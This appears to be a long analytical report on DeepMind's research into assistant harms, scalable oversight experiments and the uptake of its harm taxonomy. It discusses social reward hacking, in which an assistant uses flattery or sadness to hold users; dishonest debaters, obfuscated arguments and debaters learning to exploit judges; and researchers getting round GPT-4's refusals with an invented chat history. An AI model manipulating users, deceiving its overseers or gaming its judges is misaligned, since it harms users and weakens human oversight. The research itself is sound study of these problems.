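Trust in an assistant can mean two things. Marta may trust it to be competent, for example to count her steps correctly and give sound advice about knees. She may also trust it to be aligned with her, meaning that it uses its competence for her benefit. A record of accurate advice is evidence of competence, but trust in its alignment depends on what the developer trained the assistant to do, how the developer makes money and whether anyone independent has checked.

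In one of the report's examples, a fitness assistant claims to work for the health of its user, Marta, but its developer has also built it to maximise the time she spends with it. Marta would be wrong to trust it even if she confirmed that every fact it gave her was right. A more skilful assistant would be worse for her, because it would be better at keeping her in the app.

Gabriel and colleagues accept trust that matches a system's real ability, but they object to developers encouraging trust through a feeling of closeness, which is evidence of neither competence nor alignment. A warm voice can convince Marta that the assistant cares about her, which is what she is least able to check.

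Their remedies include cutting phrases like "I feel", reminding users that they are talking to a machine, linking claims to sources, and telling users when the assistant is trying to change their behaviour. These have drawbacks. An assistant with a poor memory for personal details would seem less like a friend, but Marta would have to explain her bad knee every time. Selective openness can also mislead. The fitness assistant could truthfully tell her that it aims to improve her health and never mention its other aim.

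### When a relationship is appropriate

To judge longer attachments between users and assistants, Gabriel and colleagues borrow four values from human relationships. An appropriate relationship benefits the user on balance, leaves her room to develop, respects her ability to decide for herself, and involves care for her needs. They use these values only to rule out bad relationships, because users can reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant is.

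An assistant that always agrees with its user may fail to support her personal development, since she never has to reconsider anything. The report quotes a user of Replika, a companion app, who liked having a partner with no family, no ego and no bad days. Someone who gets used to such a partner may find other people harder to put up with.

Emotional dependence on an assistant threatens the user's ability to make her own decisions, because a company could exploit an attachment that she cannot bear to end. The relationship is more unequal than one between people, since a friend who exploits her may lose her respect or face her anger, while an assistant has no feelings for her to hurt.

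Dependence can also be practical. In another of the report's examples, a visually impaired man doesn't register for a programme that would help him get around the city, because his assistant already helps him do that. If the company then withdraws the assistant, he has neither the programme nor the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that developers who let people rely on them this heavily take on duties resembling those of doctors and therapists, including a duty to protect users when a service closes.

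### Social reward hacking

The agent that went round in circles in the racing game was reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. With an assistant, the reward can come from the user, who rates its replies or keeps talking. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point out that most alignment research treats the user's goals as fixed. But a relationship with an assistant can change what the user wants and whether she thinks she is getting it.

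This makes another kind of reward hacking possible. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues, such as flattering the user or expressing sadness when the user says goodbye, to win short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for long conversations. In training, the assistant learns that people stay longer when it says it missed them. Tom, who lives alone, talks to it for 20 minutes a day, and it tells him it missed him. Six months later he talks to it for two hours a day, gives it five stars and has stopped going to his choir. The assistant has improved on every measure the developer collects. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the problem is hard to notice because Tom's ratings are sincere.

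Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues propose "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other. In Tom's case, a developer would have to look beyond the conversation, perhaps by asking him whether he still sees his friends and whether he would have chosen this arrangement at the start. The argument is plausible, but neither the human-likeness test nor the manipulation experiments examined it.

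### Dependence and paternalism

The obvious objection is that Tom is an adult, and a company that decided two hours was too long would be treating him like a child. People give up choirs when they marry, get a dog or take up computer games, and friendships change their preferences too.

Safety measures can also hurt the users they are meant to protect. When the company behind Replika introduced such measures in early 2023, its previously affectionate AI companions became cold. Users said they were heartbroken, and one compared the change to a partner being lobotomised. Whatever its reasons, the company had altered relationships that its customers had chosen.

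Gabriel and colleagues accept part of this objection. They warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions at odds with a user's own idea of his interests, which is one reason their standard for relationships is minimal. Most of their recommendations restrict the developer rather than the user. Tom can still be as fond of his assistant as he likes, even if the company may not design it to say that it missed him. They suggest pop-up reminders for adults after long sessions, and mention firm time limits only as something to offer parents.

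This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some adults want an assistant that says it missed them, and a rule against designing for dependence would deny them that. To defend the rule, Gabriel and colleagues need a reason to discount that wish. The 2025 paper's reason is that the product may have created it. But friends and spouses shape people's wishes too, so this reason alone would discredit almost everything people want. The argument is stronger when the influence was hidden, it helped the company's figures and leaving has become very hard. Those conditions might apply to Tom, but they would not apply to a woman who read how a companion app worked, chose it anyway and could give it up next week.

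Gabriel's published position has shifted, at least in emphasis. In 2020 he was mainly concerned with disagreement between people, although he noted that hardship can teach someone to want little. The 2024 report set minimum conditions for relationships with assistants and left users to explore what a good one would be. The 2025 paper treats the user's changing preferences as part of the alignment problem and aims to describe what such relationships should be like. This aim is more ambitious and easier to criticize as paternalistic, because someone has to decide which changes in a person are good.

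The group's experiments cannot yet show how common cases like Tom's are, because participants in the human-likeness study talked to the chatbot only once, for at most 20 minutes, and the manipulation study left out companionship and romance. A rule against assistants that pretend to miss people doesn't need evidence of how common these cases are, because most users would lose little by it. Limits on how long or how closely an adult may engage with an assistant would need that evidence, from studies that follow users for months.

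## How this work differs from experiments on human oversight of AI

In the manipulation and human-likeness studies, participants talked to an AI system that might harm them. Oversight experiments may look the same to a volunteer, but they test how well people can supervise similar systems. Participants judge an AI system's work, often with help from another AI system, and the researchers count how often they are right.

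### Why training AI on human judgement calls for experiments

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for oversight experiments while working at OpenAI. Their argument starts with how developers teach an AI system what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions about which of two answers or actions is better. They train a model to predict the replies, then train the AI system to choose what that model predicts people will prefer.

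Only technical problems would remain if people always judged well, but people have biases, lack expert knowledge, and run out of time and patience. Suppose raters who know little about tax prefer confident explanations of tax rules to correct ones. The system will learn to sound confident, and its ratings will go up. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highest. They expect the problem to grow as AI improves, because a more capable system can find wrong answers that are harder to spot.

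Irving and Askell conclude that developers need to know which questions people answer well, and whether training, teamwork or a different way of asking would help. Only experiments with people can settle this, and most AI safety researchers aren't trained to run them, so Irving and Askell call on social scientists to help. They say the experiments can start before AI improves, with people playing the AI systems' parts.

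### Debate

Most of their paper is about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning.

In one of their examples, two systems argue about where someone should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The traveller might never have thought of the passport herself, but she can follow the argument about it.

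Irving and Askell hoped that the best way to win a debate is to tell the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to expose. This hypothesis depends on the judge. A judge who gives up a prejudice once a debater points it out will reach better answers than she could alone. But if she enjoys having her prejudices confirmed, she will reward whichever debater confirms them, and training will make the debaters better at confirming them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some level of ability, and they did not know whether people were above it.

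Their own trials were informal. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the one pixel that each debater chose to reveal. The honest debater usually won. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who heard the whole debate sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice.

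A proper experiment needs questions that the researchers can answer but the judge can't. Developers would want to use debate on questions that nobody can answer yet, since they could train a system directly on any answers they already had. Success in an experiment is therefore evidence for this use only if people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. Irving and Askell listed this as an open question.

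### Experiments with human judges and stand-ins

In the earliest experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people debates of one or two turns about hard reading questions, but this did not make them significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debating team. In each debate, two debaters read a science fiction story and argued about a difficult question on it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and short verified quotations.

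Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the study. Six participants were also on the research team. When GPT-4 took over as debater and consultant, the results of the two methods did not differ. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could not yet argue or deceive as well as people.

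Human judges are slow and expensive, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) replaced them with language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, mostly with weaker models as judges. The researchers meant this gap in ability to resemble the future gap between AI systems and people. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images.

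Debate beat consultancy across the nine sets. This was an easy comparison, as Kenton and colleagues admit, because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test compares judges' answers after a debate with their answers without one. On reading questions where only the debaters could see the text, most judges did better after a debate. On questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse.

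Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI system chose which side to argue, which is closer to real use. Judges were as likely to believe a lone consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though a little worse at accepting a right one. The researchers read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A person might or might not have noticed these mistakes, and Kenton and colleagues name the lack of human judges as a limitation.

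In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges and weaker AI judges on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 human participants each judged a claim about a little-known technical subject, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed about the same with a consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

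The debate readers started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Random guessing would have been right half the time. When the researchers combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. These models could already answer most of the questions, so the comparison with people is imperfect, but it suggests that a model is a poor substitute for a human judge. The mixed results from Google DeepMind's 2024 study are therefore weak evidence about how well people would do.

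### Google DeepMind's assisted raters

AI can also help paid raters judge AI output without using debate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had paid raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. More reliable raters had already labelled the sentences. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted its sources, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

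| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with raters deciding the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the evidence it had found | 91.3% |

The combination works because a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, while the fact-checker was right on only 60.5%. Giving them to the raters gained about 30 correct verdicts.

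In nine further groups, raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing them only search results and quotations improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, made no difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that people skipped the arguments because they were twice as long as any other kind of help.

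The best figure, 91.3%, is probably slightly too high. The researchers chose the cut-off for "least sure" from the same sentences they used to measure the result, and they let earlier participants, who had some practice, return. In a later round, the average unaided rater had improved to 82.7%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters worse.

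*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes what Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had done over the previous two years. Most of the team's work on human oversight in that period consisted of debate experiments that it had not yet published. The published part includes the study of raters and a theoretical paper on "obfuscated arguments", a trick in which a dishonest debater splits a question into so many hard parts that an honest opponent can't find the false one.

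Suppose a liar breaks a false claim into 100 difficult steps (the numbers here are invented). His opponent is sure that something is wrong but can't say where. In the team's proposed solution, she gives a probability for each step. If she gives each one 97% and the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 5%. The liar must then show which probability is unreasonable, but he can't, because he made the steps too obscure for anyone to judge.

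In the experiments described above, the AI debaters were general-purpose models that the researchers had only instructed to debate. Other researchers have trained models to do it. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), for example, had a model practise against itself, which made judges more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and co-authors tested whether debate training also makes a system less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly. RLAIF is the usual method of training on feedback from an AI system instead of a person. In the paper's debates, one AI player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper provided the first evidence that debate training has this effect. They add that in another study, with a weaker model as judge, the debaters also learned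 to exploit the judge.

### Five points of comparison

| | Oversight experiments | Harm studies at the human interaction layer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can people tell whether an AI system's work is right? | What happens to people who use the system or see its output? |
| Participant | A supervisor, whose verdicts could train or check the system | A person the system may harm |
| Source of the right answer | A key that the researchers hold, such as the text of a story or reliable raters' labels | Often none. The researchers compare groups, and someone has to judge whether a difference is bad. |
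| Result | Accuracy under different methods, such as 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy | The size of an effect on people, such as an AI system flipping 62% of opinions on finance where information cards flipped 35% |
| What a negative result would change | If people judge badly, developers should change the training method or keep AI away from those questions. | If no harm appears, the developer can worry less about that harm from that system in that setting. |

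"Negative" means bad news in the oversight column and good news in the other. Irving and Askell would welcome early evidence that people can't judge debates, because it would leave time to try another method or to slow down dangerous development through policy. They worried more about an experiment that wrongly showed success.

A harm study that finds no harm is less informative, because the harm may be rare or may appear only after months of use. But a failed prediction can matter a great deal. For example, Akbulut and colleagues' public policy result weakened the case for counting manipulative techniques instead of running experiments.

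### The same sessions scored twice

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred people with high blood pressure each want to know whether a particular cold remedy is safe for them. Pharmacists have already determined the correct answer for each remedy. Each person answers alone, then talks to a persuasive AI system that argues for one answer, and then answers again.

| | AI argues for the right answer (160 people) | AI argues for the wrong answer (40 people) | Everyone (200 people) |
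|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the conversation | 88 | 22 | 110 (55%) |
| Right after the conversation | 150 | 8 | 158 (79%) |

An oversight researcher would first notice that people's accuracy rose from 55% to 79%. But the AI system alone was right 80% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. In a real experiment of this general kind, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model substantially outperformed both the model and their own unaided efforts. Here, people outperformed only their unaided efforts. They were also poor supervisors, rejecting only eight of the system's 40 wrong answers, although 22 of the 40 people given those answers had the right answer before the conversation.

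A harm researcher would look at what happened to each person. If nobody switched to an answer that contradicted the AI's advice, 14 people gave up a correct answer and may now take a remedy that raises their blood pressure, while 62 people dropped a wrong answer and are safer. The researcher would also read the transcripts and find that the AI system frightened 90 people with a story about a sudden death. The accuracy score counts 75 of them as successes because they ended up with the right answer. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a harm even when things turn out well, so under their definition all 90 were harmed.

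Now suppose the developer removes the frightening stories, and 145 people finish with the right answer instead of 158. Which version is better depends partly on why the people are there. If they are paid raters whose verdicts will train a medical chatbot for millions of users, having 13 fewer right answers could do a lot of damage. If they are patients, they have a strong claim not to be frightened into agreeing, although the 13 who now end up with the wrong answer might have preferred to be frightened into the right one.

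### Where the two kinds of research overlap

The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. The three-layer framework also calls for behavioural experiments, at the human interaction layer, and some researchers worked on both projects. Irving and Kenton co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy. Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote the 2022 version, led an earlier stage of the work on assisted raters with Irving, according to the acknowledgements in the 2025 paper. The two groups did not merge, though. In the July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar credit the manipulation experiments to a "partner team".

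Overreliance concerns both harm researchers and oversight researchers. The 2021 taxonomy lists it as a risk to users who treat a system as human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for its technical safety research, lists it as a risk to supervision, because a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues measured overreliance in raters by checking whether they did worse with a wrong assistant than with none. A harm researcher could use the same measure on patients. The result for raters is some evidence for the risk listed in the taxonomy, though checking sentences for pay is very different from asking a trusted chatbot about a headache.

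Some oversight experiments could also measure harm directly. Irving and Askell describe a study in which employers received about 5,000 CVs that were alike except for the names, and the names affected how often the employers replied. They suggest testing whether a few rounds of debate would reduce this kind of bias. Nobody knows which applicant deserved the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so the experimenters could partly check the decisions. The participants would supervise the decision, and the harm would fall on the applicants.

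The distinction between supervisor and affected person is hardest to keep with ordinary users. Tom, the lonely man whose assistant tells him that it missed him, gives it five stars. If the developer trains on users' ratings, Tom is supervising the system while it harms him. The sad goodbye that keeps him talking also distorts the ratings that are supposed to correct such behavior. Testing how accurately Tom judges the assistant would require finding out whether his five stars reflect what is good for him, which is a question about harm.

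The two programmes can miss different things. Oversight experiments on factual sentences, however well run, could miss that a model's stories always have male villains. A study of a chatbot's effects on thousands of users might not show whether people would notice errors in a long piece of code that no user reads.

### Do taxonomies make testable claims?

An oversight researcher might object that a taxonomy can't be wrong because it only groups harms together, whereas Irving and Askell put forward a hypothesis that experiments could count against. The wording of the 2021 paper makes this worse, since a statement that a model "may" contribute to fraud is compatible with any amount of fraud, including none.

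The objection is largely right about the list of 21 entries, but the paper also makes claims that can be tested. It predicts that models will make scams cheaper by taking over the conversation with the victim, which someone could check against scammers' costs. It also argues that people may rely so much on a very accurate model that it does more damage than a poor one. An experiment could vary a model's accuracy and count how many people follow its mistakes. Researchers could also partly test the grouping by asking strangers to sort the same incidents and seeing whether they agree. The false medical answer, which fits two areas, suggests that they often wouldn't.

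The hypothesis behind debate is also harder to refute than it looks, because it concerns the best possible debaters and experiments can use only the debaters available. When GPT-4's debates did not help, Michael and colleagues could say that GPT-4 was not skilled enough. Kenton and colleagues stayed optimistic after mixed results, partly because they had not trained their models to debate or to judge debates. Both explanations are reasonable, and work on training debaters has begun to test the second. But a supporter could keep offering explanations like these for years, just as a taxonomy can keep its claims hard to refute by saying that harms "may" occur.

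Either kind of claim becomes testable when researchers decide, before the experiment, what result would count against it. The 2021 paper contains few such decisions, while the later harm studies contain more. For example, Hong and colleagues set the main measure of their biology trial before it began.

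## Use by other researchers, standards bodies and governments

Weidinger and colleagues wanted the 2021 taxonomy to help organisations make decisions, so it matters whether anyone outside DeepMind used it. An organisation has adopted the taxonomy if it says that its own framework follows it, even with changes. A paper that mentions the taxonomy while discussing something else has only cited it. If another framework has similar categories, they may come from the taxonomy or from a source that both drew on.

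Explicit adoption means that researchers name a DeepMind publication as their source and build on its categories. Citation means that they mention it to support a point but organise their work in their own way. Resemblance means that the ideas are similar but may come from elsewhere. One document can contain all three, so each shared idea needs to be classified separately.

### A benchmark built on the taxonomy

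The clearest case of adoption is *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at the company LibrAI and at universities in Abu Dhabi and Melbourne. It explicitly builds on the 2021 taxonomy and turns five of its six areas into 939 questions that a responsible language model should not simply answer.

| DeepMind's area, 2021 | Types of harm in Do-Not-Answer | Questions |
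|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | Sensitive information about organisations or governments; private information about people | 248 |
| Malicious uses | Illegal activities; unethical or unsafe actions; cheaper disinformation | 243 |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and discrimination; toxic language; adult content | 176 |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm, for example in medicine or law | 155 |
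| Human-computer interaction harms | Mental health or overreliance crises; treating the chatbot as human | 117 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | None | 0 |

Wang and colleagues say they dropped the last area because they were testing text-only models that cannot operate other software. This is a weak reason, since a text-only model still uses electricity and can still take work from a translator. A better reason is that no single question to a model can reveal such harms.

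They also moved the risk of leading users to unethical acts from the misinformation category to malicious uses, and added adult content. The 12 types of harm omit exclusionary norms and worse performance for some languages. The remedy for poor answers in Czech, for example, is better answers, which a test of refusals cannot measure.

Do-Not-Answer's larger change was to turn the harms in the 2021 taxonomy into test questions. In the area of human-computer interaction, the taxonomy warned about systems that seem human and gain users' trust. Do-Not-Answer contains questions from users who treat the chatbot as human, and a model passes if it declines or corrects them. A model that passes could still become a lonely user's closest companion over six months.

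Wang and colleagues counted a response as safe if the model refused, disputed the question's assumptions, or gave general advice with suitable disclaimers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. They chose this design because people and programs can judge refusals easily, and they accept that it may bias the selection of questions. Of the six models they tested, Meta's LLaMA-2 did best and the Chinese model ChatGLM2 did worst. This is evidence that LLaMA-2 is cautious, but the test could not measure whether it also refused harmless requests.

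GPT-4 drafted the questions. Because it tended to refuse, the researchers gave it an invented chat history in which it had just listed their risk areas, then asked it for examples. They rewrote or removed questions that turned out to be harmless, such as how to scare someone, which an adult might ask before playing with a child. DeepMind's categories thus shaped the questions through the examples GPT-4 produced for them.

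*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) in turn uses the Do-Not-Answer dataset. It describes the risk areas as part of the dataset, without mentioning DeepMind in that description. But its summary of the human-computer interaction area, "risks from LLMs engaging users in conversation", is close to the cause given in DeepMind's 2021 paper. A count of citations to the 2021 paper could miss this kind of influence.

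*A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) extends Do-Not-Answer with questions that a model should sometimes answer, which partly fixes the problem with refusals. Evaluators ask up to five questions specific to each risk area, because a general verdict of "harmful" would not help a developer find the fault. One question is whether publishing the response might violate a government's policies or laws. The 2021 taxonomy listed illegitimate censorship as a harm that models could assist, but under this question a model could lose marks for a truthful answer about a banned subject. Datasets based on the same taxonomy can therefore differ in which responses count as harmful.

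### Other uses of the three layers

Xu and colleagues, writing about disagreement between annotators, named the 2023 framework as their source and used its three terms. They matched the layers to periods in the history of language technology and also changed the human interaction layer by placing research on bias and interpretability there. Under the original definition, a bias test that counts the women in 100 generated pictures of nurses is a capability test, because nobody uses the system or reacts to its output. Counting existing tests by the altered definition would give many more studies of human interaction than Rauh and colleagues found.

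The 2025 paper on evaluation science also applies the layers to misinformation, much as the 2023 paper did. The framework had gained supporters at other companies and universities by then, but Weidinger and Isaac co-wrote both papers, so the 2025 paper is not an example of independent adoption.

Other recent work resembles the framework but cites different sources. *The Missing Variable* (2025) takes its account of sociotechnical systems from a 2024 textbook and its methods partly from safety-critical industries. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) repeats the common criticism that AI tests neglect people, and proposes a remedy from human-centred design, an older tradition of developing products by testing them with users.

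*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) looks closest to DeepMind's framework because it also has three layers: abstract knowledge of what a model can do, contextual knowledge of what happens in a particular setting, and systematic knowledge of effects across organisations and over time. In one of its examples, observation of a workplace found extra work and hidden friction where companies might have assumed from test scores that generative AI would save time.

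These layers sort evidence differently from DeepMind's. Red teaming is contextual in the 2026 scheme, whereas Weidinger and colleagues treat it as a capability test. A two-year study of nurses at 20 hospitals would provide systematic knowledge in the 2026 scheme, but it could belong to DeepMind's human interaction layer. Moving from narrow tests to wide ones is a natural way to organise evidence, so the two groups could easily have arrived at three layers independently.

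### The US profile for generative AI

In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a guide to the risks of generative AI under an executive order from President Biden. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, applies NIST's voluntary general framework, released in January 2023, to generative AI. Its reference list includes the 2021, 2022 and 2023 papers by Weidinger and colleagues, and Do-Not-Answer.

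In one place, NIST also seems to have borrowed the taxonomies' wording. It warns that models may "leak, generate, or correctly infer" sensitive information about people, and adds that even a wrong inference can do harm. The 2021 taxonomy used the same awkward "correctly", and the 2022 version added the same point about wrong inferences. NIST links to the 2022 version on that page.

NIST's 12 risks do not follow DeepMind's six areas, however. A rough matching gives the following.

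| DeepMind's area, 2022 | Closest risks in the NIST profile |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Harmful bias or homogenisation; dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Information hazards | Data privacy; information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Misinformation harms | Confabulation, meaning false content stated confidently |
| Malicious uses | Information security; information integrity, which also covers accidental falsehoods |
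| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-AI configuration |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Environmental impacts; intellectual property |
| None | Obscene, degrading or abusive content; faults in components from outside suppliers |

The NIST profile and DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy both list bias, privacy and false statements, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because any careful group would probably list them. Unlike the taxonomy, the profile has no separate entry for jobs and inequality. Its entry on human-AI configuration includes "algorithmic aversion", in which people distrust a useful system, while the taxonomy covered only excessive trust. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which the taxonomy did not estimate. NIST also left out speculative risks from future systems, which the taxonomy's "anticipated" category existed largely to cover.

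The profile also describes levels of risk that resemble DeepMind's three layers. According to NIST, a risk may exist in a model or system, in a particular application, or in the wider "ecosystem", for example when many employers rely on the same model and all make the same mistakes. The middle level differs from DeepMind's because it concerns a use of the technology, not specifically the people involved. The profile cites the 2023 framework on the erosion of public trust but does not credit it for these levels.

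### The international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second in a series that governments began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It cites the 2024 report on assistants and labels it industry-affiliated, a term for work published by an AI company or written mostly by its employees. The 2026 report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

These categories come from work separate from DeepMind's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) already used them, and NIST suggests a similar grouping, which it credits partly to the report's 2024 interim version. The categories sort risks by how they arise, so the 2025 edition classes bias as a malfunction, whereas DeepMind gave it its own area.

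The 2025 edition resembled DeepMind's taxonomy more in the risks it covered than in how it grouped them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the edition's systemic risks, including effects on the labour market, the environment, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2021 paper had discussed. The edition also covered the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it no longer covers bias, the environment, privacy or copyright, several of which are central to DeepMind's taxonomy. It leaves such wider concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

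Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy, belonged to the 2026 writing group, and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report on assistants, was an informal reviewer. Their involvement makes it more likely that the writers knew DeepMind's work, but it does not establish that any particular idea came from it.

The term "systemic risk" also has different meanings in different documents. In the 2026 edition, a systemic risk arises from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society "rather than directly from AI capabilities", which is close to DeepMind's systemic impact layer. According to the same edition, the European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A company could therefore examine systemic risk in the European sense by testing its model's capabilities, and learn very little about systemic impact in DeepMind's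 sense.

The two sources also distinguish persuasion from manipulation differently. The 2026 glossary counts emotional appeals as persuasion, and describes manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or understanding. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear and guilt as manipulative techniques. If an assistant openly tried to make Marta feel guilty about skipping a run, it could be persuading her under the first definition and manipulating her under the second.

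*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites the layers more directly, using the 2023 framework to support the point that tests of single systems can miss harm further downstream. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to this agenda, including researchers from AI companies and government institutes. The agenda has its own four parts (risk assessment, development, control and the resilience of society) and does not adopt the layers. Yoshua Bengio, the first author, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence of influence.

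### Rival frameworks

Other groups published similar ideas at about the same time. Shelby and colleagues (2023) at Google Research wrote their own taxonomy, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. When a later author writes about "sociotechnical harms", the phrase could come from them, from DeepMind or from older research available to both. Renee Shelby also co-wrote DeepMind's 2024 report on assistants, so even the influence of the two Google groups is hard to separate.

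The NIST privacy page refers to representational and allocative harms, a distinction that the 2021 taxonomy also makes. The page links to the 2022 taxonomy, the paper by Shelby and colleagues, and another paper on representational harms, so NIST's writers could have taken the distinction from any of them.

Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2023) worked on the social impact of generative AI. Xu and colleagues cite them together with Weidinger and colleagues for the claim that evaluators must look beyond a model's capabilities to its social context. If a company's policy made that claim, it would not be clear from the claim alone which group had persuaded the company, or whether both had.

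Anyone can also learn the engineering behind the framework from Leveson, without relying on DeepMind. She developed systems-theoretic process analysis, a way of finding hazards in the interactions between parts, people and surroundings. The 2026 international report defines this method. Using the terms "capability", "human interaction" and "systemic impact" together is therefore better evidence of DeepMind's influence than a general concern with context.

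### Other AI companies

Companies were already sorting harms in their own ways. According to Wang and colleagues, in 2022 Anthropic's researchers collected 38,961 attacks on language models in 20 categories. Meta's safety prompts for LLaMA-2 had three broad categories: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice. Such categories suit a team looking for bad answers, but Meta's three leave out most of DeepMind's concerns about jobs, the environment and long relationships with chatbots.

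Researchers at Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic co-wrote the 2025 paper, which supports testing in context, but this does not commit their employers to that approach. In the same paper, Weidinger and colleagues complain that companies still use static benchmarks, even to decide on releases, citing documents from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples.

### Vocabulary and practice

Do-Not-Answer changed practice, since its makers ran the questions on six models and published them for others to use. But it tested models' answers, which many existing tests already did. Most tests that used the taxonomy were of this kind, which the DeepMind group itself came to consider insufficient.

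There is much less evidence of change at the outer layers. According to the Singapore Consensus, audits based on system safety remain uncommon. Nearly three years after the framework came out, Bengio and colleagues listed trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a gradual release as in medicine, among the research still needed. Such trials would be studies at the human interaction layer. The gap is probably due more to cost and weak incentives than to a failure to understand the idea.

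To show that the framework changed a company's practice, one would need to know what the company tested before and after, and why its testing changed. A new study of users would be good evidence if the company's staff said they ran it because of the framework, but weaker evidence if a lawsuit had just accused the company's chatbot of harming someone. Public documents often give a test's result but not the reason for running it.

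The obstacle may lie outside the research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives and can be held to account. Buyers could provide some of those incentives, though Weidinger and colleagues note that organisations' procurement guidelines also rely on static benchmarks. For example, a hospital that asked for a trial with its own nurses before buying a summarising tool would give the supplier a reason to run one.

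## Use inside Google and the problem of a developer judging itself

Google should be the easiest place to find the three-layer framework in use, because it employed everyone who wrote it. But it also has an interest in releasing its products, and most of what outsiders know about its safety testing comes from its own staff.

### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini Ultra

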